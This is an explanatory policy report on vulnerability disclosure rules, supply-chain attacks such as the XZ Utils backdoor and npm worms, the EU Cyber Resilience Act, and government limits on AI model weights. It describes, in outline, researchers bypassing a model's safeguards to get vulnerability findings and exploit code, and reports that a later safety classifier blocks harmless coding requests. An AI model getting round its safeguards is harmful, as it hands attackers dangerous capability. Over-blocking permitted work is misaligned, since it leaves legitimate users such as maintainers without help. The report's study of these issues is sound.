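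*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule published that May by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed requiring export licences for every destination except Canada. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The bureau also planned a general policy of refusing licences for products with zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. Published information was already exempt from export control, so a researcher could have announced a flaw publicly without a licence, but might have needed one to report it privately to a foreign maintainer.

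Google expected to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a security specialist at the company, wrote that the controls could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between engineers. Officials had said information about a vulnerability and its causes would be exempt, but Google believed the rule would sometimes cover it. Part of the problem came from the American draft. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain had implemented the same agreement without affecting vulnerability reporting.

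The draft never took effect, so these objections remained predictions, and some came from companies that would have had to apply for the licences. Just Security also warned that unclear wording could deter security firms or add to their legal costs. There is little sign that the international control achieved its original purpose. The European Union had it on its list from 2015, but Hinck reports continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. The control required a licence for exports rather than banning them, so governments may have approved some of those sales.

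After many critical comments, the Commerce Department withdrew the draft. American negotiators tried to narrow the international wording in December 2016 and failed, then succeeded a year later. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who advised the delegation, wrote in The Hill that they wanted to prevent unintended consequences for internet defences. The new text covered software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than anything that operated or communicated with it. It also exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. Virus Bulletin welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), because the old wording could also have hindered work against botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

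The American rules that followed are much narrower than the 2015 draft. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), exploits themselves are not controlled and published software is outside the rules. Researchers may also privately disclose an exploit to a foreign vendor without a licence, but only if the recipient is responsible for repairing the flaw or coordinating the repair. Sending controlled tools to government bodies in many countries, including those that most concern the US government, still requires a licence, even to fix a flaw. In one of the bureau's examples, an American who trains a partner company's security staff needs a licence because a few officials from such a country will attend. Defenders waited about eight years after the 2013 agreement for guidance this specific.

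### China's 48-hour rule and Log4Shell

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), an Atlantic Council study, reproduces the full text. Companies that supply network products, including software, must report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless two ministries agree. They also may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. The European Union now requires reporting too, but only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

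The Chinese rule could harm defenders in two ways. Researchers who are unsure whether it applies to them might report less, or report only to the state. The state also learns of flaws before they are fixed, and its hackers might use them.

Less than three months after the rule took effect, Chen Zhaojun, a Chinese researcher at Alibaba Cloud, found one of the most serious flaws in years. Chen emailed the Apache Software Foundation about it on 24 November 2021. The flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, was in Log4j, an open-source library that programs use to record events. Attackers could exploit it by getting a program to record a line of text, such as a chat message in the game Minecraft. By one estimate, a tenth of digital systems were vulnerable. By 9 December Chen had written again to warn the maintainers that people were discussing the flaw.

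Chen had followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. The ministry seems to have learned of the flaw about two weeks after Apache did, according to Just Security's *Empowering Security Researchers Will Improve Global Cybersecurity*.

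The legal basis for the suspension is unclear. The rule allowed Chen to tell Apache, since Apache supplied the product. Just Security notes that companies must report flaws in their own systems within 48 hours, but that their duties are less clear when they find flaws elsewhere. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's contract. Losing a partnership for six months was a mild penalty for such a large company, but other Chinese companies could see that the ministry had punished a rival for a report that met international norms.

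Scott and colleagues looked for signs of deterrence in the public credits that suppliers give to people who report flaws. They checked whether credits to Chinese organisations fell after any of three dates: July 2020, when a draft law with the reporting duty appeared; July 2021, when the government published the rule; and September 2021, when it took effect.

| Supplier | Records | Credits to Chinese organisations |
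|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change at the three dates |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | Fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July 2020 |
| Red Hat | 3,307 | No significant change at the three dates, but an earlier fall in April 2017 |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change at the three dates |
| F5 | 335 | None identified in any period |

The study tested the fall at Microsoft with a statistical model that predicted Chinese credits from earlier Chinese credits and credits to everyone else. The model predicted about 27 a month from July 2020 onward, but the actual average was about 11, which is 61% lower (95% interval 37% to 86%). The model used one predictor, although its developers recommend at least five, and the study calls the result only "moderately convincing".

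The most likely cause of the fall was the US Commerce Department's decision on 5 June 2020 to add the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. Qihoo had earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits at Microsoft before July 2020, but only 11 of the 230 after that. The timing of the other large Chinese contributors' reports doesn't fit a reaction to the draft law, since Tencent kept reporting for a few more months, while Baidu and Alibaba had mostly stopped in early 2019. Microsoft also cut some of its rewards for reports in 2020, but other researchers kept reporting the type of flaw that Qihoo had specialised in.

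The trade restriction on Qihoo, a Chinese company, may therefore have deprived Microsoft's users of one of their best sources of flaw reports. The loss may be smaller than the drop in credits, because reports with no named country rose by a similar amount at the same time. Microsoft might have stopped naming Qihoo while it worked through reports it already had.

The study could also have missed an effect of the Chinese rule. The study appeared only a year after the rule took effect, and a supplier may take months to credit a report. Public credits omit flaws that researchers reported only to the state or never looked for.

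Later research makes changes in these counts even harder to interpret. The security-law publication Lawfare found that a few individuals produced much of the Chinese teams' work. Yuki Chen alone found 68% of the flaws that Qihoo's Vulcan team reported to Microsoft. When someone like Chen changes jobs, a company's count can fall sharply without any change in the law. According to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, Chinese researchers supplied 27% of all vulnerabilities reported to Apple, Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. That figure shows how much reporting would be lost if they stopped, but it combines the years before and after the rule, so it can't isolate the rule's effect.

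There is stronger evidence of harm from what the state does with the reports. According to The Record, a second Atlantic Council study found in 2023 that Chinese authorities share them with state-sponsored hackers, who then exploit the flaws. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, published the same year, describes the 48-hour duty as still in force. American agencies also keep some of the flaws they find for their own operations, after a case-by-case review. Scott and colleagues noted that public documents did not make clear how this review treats flaws the government learns about through information-sharing schemes. The same question matters for Gold Eagle, although participation is voluntary.

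### How far the comparison with model weights goes

Open weights cross borders as easily as the source code that the encryption rules tried to control. Those rules also did little about foreign software, and according to Sophos, American companies imported encryption products that had no export restrictions. An American limit on publishing weights would likewise not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its own.

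Broad definitions are likely to cause problems in rules on model weights too. A rule on every model that can write exploits would also affect maintainers who need to know whether a flaw is serious, much as the 2015 draft would have affected researchers. The Wassenaar members reduced this problem by exempting people who share information to repair flaws. A company that hosts a model can make a similar exception by checking who its customers are. Such checks do not work for weights that anyone can download, and even when weights are released privately to approved defenders, one careless recipient could let them leak.

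Bernstein's court victory offers limited support to developers of open weights. The majority protected source code because programmers read it to understand each other's ideas. They expressed no view on object code, which a computer runs directly. Weights are closer to object code, since nobody can learn a method by reading billions of numbers. The dissenting judge argued that even source code was mainly a tool for doing a job, which describes weights better than it describes Snuffle. However, the majority rejected the argument that a practical function removes speech protection, and researchers do publish weights to share scientific results.

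Exploits, and the flaw reports in a Chinese ministry's files, lose their value as operators install patches, but the weights of a capable model stay useful because the model can search for new flaws. Encryption, which was also controlled, mainly protects the people who use it, so the case for letting everyone have it was stronger than the case for publishing a model that is good at breaking into computers.

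The analogy's biggest weakness is that a frontier AI model is much harder to reproduce than Snuffle was. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a competent programmer could have rewritten it from a description. Controls therefore had little chance of keeping it from a determined foreign government. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, so withholding its weights could delay attackers who have no good substitute.

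A government might compromise, as with export-grade encryption, by letting developers publish only weakened models. Export-grade ciphers endangered even people with up-to-date browsers, because attackers could force a connection to use them. A weak model doesn't weaken anyone else's model in this way, but defenders who have nothing better may miss flaws that attackers with a stronger model can find.

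Governments can amend a bad restriction, but amending the intrusion-software control took four years, and Logjam showed that some damage can outlast the rule. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to be more cautious about publishing them than about publishing encryption code. That does not justify repeating the mistake of 2015, when regulators drafted a rule with no exemption for legitimate security research and only then asked whether it would hurt that research.

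## Security rules and suspicion aimed at open-source projects

Export controls were meant to stop dangerous code from leaving a country, but governments now also worry about the code that comes in. A ministry's computers may run thousands of open-source components written by people its officials have never met, and attackers have shown they can plant malicious code in widely used ones. Some governments have responded by giving security duties to companies that sell software, and others by looking more closely at where contributors live and who employs them.

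### Sabotage and stolen accounts

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send useful patches. The next year several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin had told them he had long-term mental health problems. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases, and one from February 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that installed it.

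Jia Tan had disguised the malicious code as test data. A script in the release archive unpacked it when a Linux distributor built the software. The script was missing from the project's public repository, so people who read the code there could not see the step that activated the backdoor. On some Linux systems, the remote-login service loads the XZ library indirectly, which would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands without logging in.

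Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should have. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases. Because the code was open, Freund could investigate without anyone's permission. But ordinary review had missed the backdoor, and he found it partly by luck.

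Other attackers steal a maintainer's account instead of spending years earning trust. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found a token that could publish to npm, it copied itself into the developer's own packages and released new versions, which infected the developers who installed them. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A similar worm, Miasma, followed in June 2026. The Atlantic Council notes that such attacks target maintainers' accounts and the systems that release code, so attackers don't need a vulnerability in any particular package.

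AI companies are exposed too. In April 2026, attackers linked to North Korea targeted software called Axios, and the attack affected a developer tool at OpenAI. According to the Atlantic Council, it could have let the attackers abuse the certificate that verifies OpenAI's software on Apple computers.

These attacks complicate the advice to install updates as quickly as possible. A hospital that updates within hours is more likely to install a compromised release before anyone detects the attack. An operator could reasonably delay routine updates for a few days and install security fixes at once, if it can tell the two apart.

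### Suspicion of foreign maintainers

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people from the kernel's list of maintainers, most of them with Russian email addresses. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they supplied sufficient documentation. Torvalds refused to reverse the decision. Another kernel developer, James Bottomley, later explained that the restriction applied to people whose employers were under American sanctions. Nobody had accused the removed maintainers of sabotage, and their code stayed in the kernel.

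American officials have since taken up the wider concern. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department not to buy hardware or software susceptible to hostile foreign influence. He issued the order after reports that a proprietary supplier, Microsoft, had used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The next month the American security company Hunted Labs reported that the only maintainer of fast-glob, an open-source tool for finding files, lived in Russia and worked for the technology company Yandex. The tool was in more than 30 of the department's pre-approved software packages. Hunted Labs found no malicious code in it, and the maintainer said that nobody had ever asked him to add any. In December Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the National Cyber Director to address foreign adversaries' influence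 over open-source code.

Officials have some reason to worry about where a maintainer lives. A government can threaten or legally compel even honest people under its control, and China already requires companies to report flaws to the state. But the XZ Utils attack is weak evidence for screening people by nationality. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or where they lived. A check on declared nationality would have relied on a false identity, which the attacker could have chosen to pass the check. The npm worm spread through the accounts of maintainers who were themselves victims.

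One person's control over the project is a more useful warning sign in both XZ and fast-glob. Lawson (2026), in *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, analysed 12,863 projects for the Linux Foundation and found that those with contributors from more organisations tended to have better security practices. The extra organisations may not be the cause, since important projects may attract both contributors and security work. Still, a second reviewer makes sabotage harder whether the first maintainer is malicious, under pressure or the victim of a stolen password. In XZ, comparing the release archive with the public repository could also have exposed the extra script.

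If nobody takes over the work after a maintainer is removed, the code remains in use without the person most likely to understand a new flaw. Before a defence department removes a package like fast-glob, it needs to know whether it has a better-maintained replacement or the staff to maintain its own copy.

### Who the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It mostly does not address nationality. Member states may separately restrict products because of "non-technical factors", which can include concerns about a supplier, if the restrictions comply with EU law.

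Most of the duties fall on manufacturers. A manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The duties can apply even if the product is free, but only if the manufacturer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Signs of commercial activity include charging a price, selling technical support for more than it costs to provide, using free software to attract customers to a paid service, and demanding personal data for purposes unrelated to improving the software. Accepting donations above a project's costs can also count, unless the project does not intend to make a profit.

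The Act therefore exempts most volunteer projects. Publishing open-source software without making money from it does not count as a commercial activity, even if companies pay for some of the development or the project releases new versions regularly. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act, and a website that merely hosts open-source packages does not become their supplier. Non-profit organisations can earn money from their software if they spend everything left after costs on non-profit goals.

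These exemptions followed years of lobbying. GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024) describes its work with legislators to avoid unintended harm to open source. The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, less than seven weeks before the first reporting deadline. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the guidance confirms the general exemption, but it is not legally binding, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It is also about 80 pages long, which is a lot to read for a volunteer who only wants to confirm that the law doesn't apply.

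The Act creates a category between manufacturers and volunteers, called open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source projects intended for commercial use and ensures they remain viable. Typical examples are foundations that host a project's code or govern its development. An individual can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations. The same organisation might be the steward of a free library and the manufacturer of a paid product, so a white paper described in the Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper* considers its status project by project.

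Stewards have to write a security policy that encourages safe development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must also report some attacks and cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act. They do not have to meet the product requirements that apply to manufacturers, and the European Commission confirms that authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act.

Companies that build products from open-source parts have much heavier duties. A manufacturer must take reasonable care that each component doesn't make its product insecure, including components from projects that the Act exempts. Depending on the risk, it might check whether the project releases regular security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run its own tests. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and repair its own product. If it writes a fix, it must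 share the code with the maintainer. It must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years after selling the product, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

About 73% of German companies use open-source components, but only around half of them help develop open-source software, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's professional society for computer scientists. The Act could change this practice, because a company that discovers a flaw can no longer keep the repair to itself.

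These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers' reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products that were already on sale. Manufacturers have to report two kinds of event:

| | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
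| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

A flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's successful test on her own computer doesn't trigger the duty. Severe incidents include attacks that could put malicious code into a product, so an infected release like those of the npm worm could come under the Act.

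Manufacturers file their reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report normally goes to ENISA and to the incident-response team of the country where the manufacturer is mainly based. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available.

### One library inside a router

Suppose a volunteer maintains a picture library like the one in the earlier example and earns nothing from it. A foundation hosts the project, helps steer its development and coordinates its security work. A company sells a router that uses the library to display images on its settings page. In 2028, after the whole Act has taken effect, the company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw in the library to take over its new routers.

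| Party | Position under the Act | Duties in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Outside the Act | None, though she may report the flaw voluntarily |
| Foundation | Open-source steward | Report the exploited flaw once it learns of it, to the extent that it is involved in the library's development; follow its security policy; cooperate with authorities on request |
| Router company | Manufacturer | Report to the authorities, warn users, tell the volunteer, repair the router and share any fix it writes |

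The company has until nine on Tuesday to send the early warning. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the warning must identify the company and the product, have a title and state whether it concerns a vulnerability or an incident. The company must also list the EU countries where it knows the router is available. By nine on Thursday, it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, any protective steps it has taken, and any that users can take. If it releases a fix the following Monday, it has 14 days from then to send a full description of the flaw and its severity.

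The company also has to warn affected customers and tell them how to protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the settings page until the update arrives. If it delays too long, the national response team can warn customers itself. The company can't wait for the volunteer, because it is responsible for the whole router, including parts it didn't write. If its engineers fix the library, they have to send her the fix, which could then protect the hospital and the bank as well. But the Act doesn't require her to accept the fix or publish a new release.

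The foundation's duty depends on how closely it works on the library. A foundation that coordinates security fixes is clearly involved in development, while one that only pays for the project's website has a weaker connection and may not be a steward. If criminals had instead broken into the foundation's build server and inserted malicious code, the foundation would have to report a severe incident on its own systems and inform affected users.

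If the attack had happened in October 2026, the company would have had to report the exploited flaw to the authorities within a day and warn its customers. It would not have had to tell the volunteer, who was best placed to repair the flaw, or share a fix with her, because that part of the Act does not apply until December 2027. The duty may never apply to older routers, since the product rules cover goods sold before that date only if the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. Most companies would probably contact her anyway, if only to get help.

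Official guidance has been less clear about when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) gives the September 2026 date for manufacturers and describes the stewards' duty without a separate date. However, the article that extends reporting to stewards takes effect only on 11 December 2027. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* is consistent with that later date, since it describes the platform as a tool for manufacturers and, "once applicable", for stewards.

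The router company might also learn that criminals have exploited the library, but only in another company's product. It is harder to say whether every manufacturer that uses the library must then report, and ENISA refers that question to the Commission's guidance.

### Objections to the Act

The most serious security objection is to reporting unfixed flaws to governments. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that dozens of government agencies could receive these reports, which intruders might steal or governments might use for spying. The experts wanted the law to bar agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks, and to delay mandatory reporting until a fix was available.

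European Union legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited the reporting duty to flaws under attack, so at least one attacker already knows about each of them. A full technical description is due only after a fix or workaround exists. A national response team can delay sharing a report with other countries for security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA receives only an outline at first. When no fix is available, officials are supposed to share information only with those who need it.

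These limits make the European rule much less dangerous than China's, which covers flaws that no attacker has found, but some risk remains. If one criminal group is using a flaw against a few victims, a leak could let many others exploit it too. Even a general description of the weak part of a router would help an attacker with a capable AI model decide where to search. The reports help defenders mainly if authorities connect attacks in different countries or warn users sooner than the manufacturer would have. Official results don't yet show whether this happens. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are both due by September 2028.

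Another objection is that fear of legal trouble might stop volunteers from publishing code. In principle, the exemptions address most of this fear, but many developers didn't know about them or were unsure whether they qualified. In Lawson's survey from early 2026, 61% of the non-commercial developers were unsure of their status under the Act, and 59% said clear guidance would reassure them about continuing to contribute. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance, so confusion may have fallen since. The survey measured worry but did not count how many developers stopped contributing.

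Volunteers could still face indirect pressure. A router company that needs to check 200 components may send each maintainer a security questionnaire. Volunteers have no duty to answer, but even ignoring repeated requests takes effort, and they already receive a growing number of AI-generated reports. Legislators anticipated part of this problem by allowing the Commission to create voluntary security attestations. A manufacturer, a user or a public body could pay to have a library assessed once, and other companies could rely on the result. This would save volunteers time only if those companies accepted the attestation instead of sending their own questions.

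Manufacturers' main complaint is cost. They face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the central product or reporting duties. Small companies can use simpler documentation and can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Manufacturers of open-source products in the Act's "important" categories can assess their own compliance if they publish their technical documentation, whereas some makers of closed products in the same categories must pay an outside assessor.

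Many companies still had a lot to do to comply with the Act in early 2026. Among the manufacturers Lawson surveyed, 41% expected to comply fully by December 2027 and 39% didn't know when they would. Only 32% produced component lists for all their products, and 51% relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes. Nearly half of the small and medium-sized European manufacturers expected to raise prices. Among all 843 respondents, 66% had little or no familiarity with the Act, up from 62% a year earlier, though the later survey reached a broader group. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own subscribers, partner communities and social media, so the figures may not represent software companies in general. Awareness elsewhere could be lower, since the foundation's audience is unusually interested in open-source policy.

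Some of the cost arises because many companies keep private forks, their own modified copies of open-source projects. They have to redo their changes whenever the original project releases a new version. Lawson found an average of 86 forks per organisation, at a total labour cost of about $258,000 per release cycle, or $3,000 per fork. A company that gives its fixes to the original project can stop maintaining some of these copies. The duty to share fixes may therefore save money as well as protect other users, if maintainers have time to review the fixes.

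There is little enforcement to assess so far because the Act's article on fines, like most of the Act, takes effect only in December 2027. The early reporting period gives companies 15 months to practise before fines apply, but also gives careless ones less reason to hurry.

### Component lists and purchasing rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act and has mostly tried to improve software security through government purchasing. In May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies' networks through updates from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered new security standards for software the government buys. His order also promoted the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components.

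With such a list, staff at the tax office in the earlier example could search for the picture library's name and version when a flaw becomes public, instead of examining every program. The list doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the flaw, and it doesn't fix it. It can also omit components inside other components. The European Act requires manufacturers to list at least the components they include directly. They don't have to publish the list, so the tax office might have to ask its supplier for a copy, although the authorities can demand one.

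European authorities can also combine information from many manufacturers' lists to see which open-source projects the EU depends on most. This would show more directly where public money for maintenance is needed than searching for foreign names among contributors would.

In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to have software suppliers sign a statement that they followed secure development practices, and said agencies could also ask for component lists. The office later clarified that the requirement did not cover open-source software that agencies downloaded directly and for free, so volunteers did not have to sign anything. Like the European Act, this put the burden on companies that sell products. But the American rule applied only to suppliers to the federal government, and it relied heavily on their own assurances.

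The Trump administration has since loosened these rules. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the common requirement and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers. This spares suppliers some paperwork that may have done little for security, but they may face different demands from different agencies, and an agency with few security specialists may ask for very little. One stricter rule remains for medical equipment. By law, makers of new internet-capable devices must list the components, including open-source ones, when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration for approval.

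CISA has taken a more cooperative approach to open source. In 2023 it published a plan to find out which open-source software the government uses and to help projects become more secure. In 2024 it worked with the Open Source Security Foundation on advice for package registries, including that they require maintainers to use a second login step besides a password. A second login step addresses stolen accounts more directly than a nationality check would, though it can't stop every worm that steals an access token from a developer's computer.

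CISA has fewer people for this work after losing roughly a third of its staff during 2025, and Gold Eagle gives it a further task. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council described American institutions that track vulnerabilities as having "historic backlogs and limited resources". Private groups have taken on some of the repair work. Poireault counted at least five new industry projects and coalitions announced within two months in 2026, but several of them mainly serve large companies or banks. Under the European Act, a router company will have to send its fix to the volunteer whether or not the company belongs to such a group. In the United States, whether the company sends the fix generally depends on its contracts and goodwill.

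## How governments restrict model weights

Laboratories cannot recall weights they have published, so governments that want to limit an open-weight model restrict other people, such as those who sell the chips, store the files or buy products built on the weights.

### Where a rule can act

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model that is good at finding software flaws and publishes the weights. An American website stores a copy. A cloud company in Virginia runs the model for paying customers, and an insurer builds the model into claims software that it also sells to a federal agency.

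| What the rule controls | Whom it reaches | Effect on weights already published abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Chip makers and cloud companies, and through them the laboratory | None, though the laboratory's next model may be later or weaker |
| Release of weights | Developers under the country's own laws | None |
| Access to hosted models | Providers and their customers | None |
| Downloading and hosting | The website, the cloud company and people who download | Copies become harder to get at home but stay available elsewhere |
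| Use by companies | The insurer | Lawful use stops, but the files remain |
| Government purchase | The agency and its suppliers | Official use stops, but the files remain |

No rule in the table can delete model weights from a computer in another country, but controls on chips can at least affect what foreign laboratories publish next. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A shortage of chips also makes a large published model more expensive to run, which could hold back an attacker who wants thousands of copies at once but not one who needs a single copy for a week.

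Rules on downloading and use mostly affect people who obey the law. An insurer's lawyers would tell it to stop using a restricted model, while a criminal could download the weights from a foreign server or keep an old copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

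### American policy before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting the publication of the open model weights then available. It based this on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act if they appeared. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the advice is now mainly of historical interest, but people on both sides of the debate still argue about marginal risk.

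In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set country-by-country caps on chip exports and created a new export category for model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since foreigners could download something at least as good. Each stronger open release could therefore have made some closed models exempt.

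The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, saying it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, supported open models and left the decision to publish weights to developers. In the plan, the administration argued that open models help organisations whose data is too sensitive to send to a provider, and that American models could become standards abroad. The AI models that the government forced off the market less than a year later were hosted ones.

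### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

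Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

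Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it covers only what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. Officials may have feared that similar prompts would unlock more of the abilities that Fable shares with Mythos, but they did not give details of the concern in their letter.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress". The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

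### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in its letter to Anthropic. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review points out.

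It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its hosted model. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer who gave a foreign colleague the weights would probably be making such an export. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

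The department could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rules do not count giving a foreigner the object code of ordinary software as a release, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

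A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, which ended the licence requirement but did not settle the legal question. In Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributes the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, and does not concede that the department lacked authority.

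The export rules also exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. An American developer that had published its weights might therefore have had a stronger defence than Anthropic, which kept its weights private and could block dangerous requests. According to Tech Policy Press, traditional export controls assume that an item moves between countries, whereas a hosted model gives users abroad only "access to capability". Congress could write a clearer rule for hosted models, but that would not solve the problem of published ones.

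### What the order cost defenders

Many security specialists objected to the order. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter asking officials to lift it. The signatories wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Defense One (2026). Katie Moussouris, who had helped to narrow the intrusion-software control, thought the order repeated that control's mistake. She argued through her company, Luta Security, that restricting the models harmed defence and did nothing to hinder attackers.

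Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. These accounts show that defenders lost a tool, but not how many repairs this delayed. The loss was probably modest for most Fable users, because Fable had been available for only three days and they could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. Mythos's partners had more to lose, because Mythos would do security work that Fable refused. Some partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for access when the order ended.

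One problem remained after Fable returned. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A maintainer who asks Fable to explain a crash may get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic expected to reduce these false alarms, but it had already set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless.

The order also gave allies a reason to rely less on American providers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a hedge. A country that follows this advice may well choose Chinese weights, which the US government can't switch off, but the country's cloud companies may hesitate to host them if they fear American sanctions.

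Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that applying the June standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because nobody can yet make safeguards that cannot be bypassed. With a clearer process, the government might have avoided issuing an order that disabled both models even for Americans, whom it did not mean to restrict.

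### Chinese models and the September advisory

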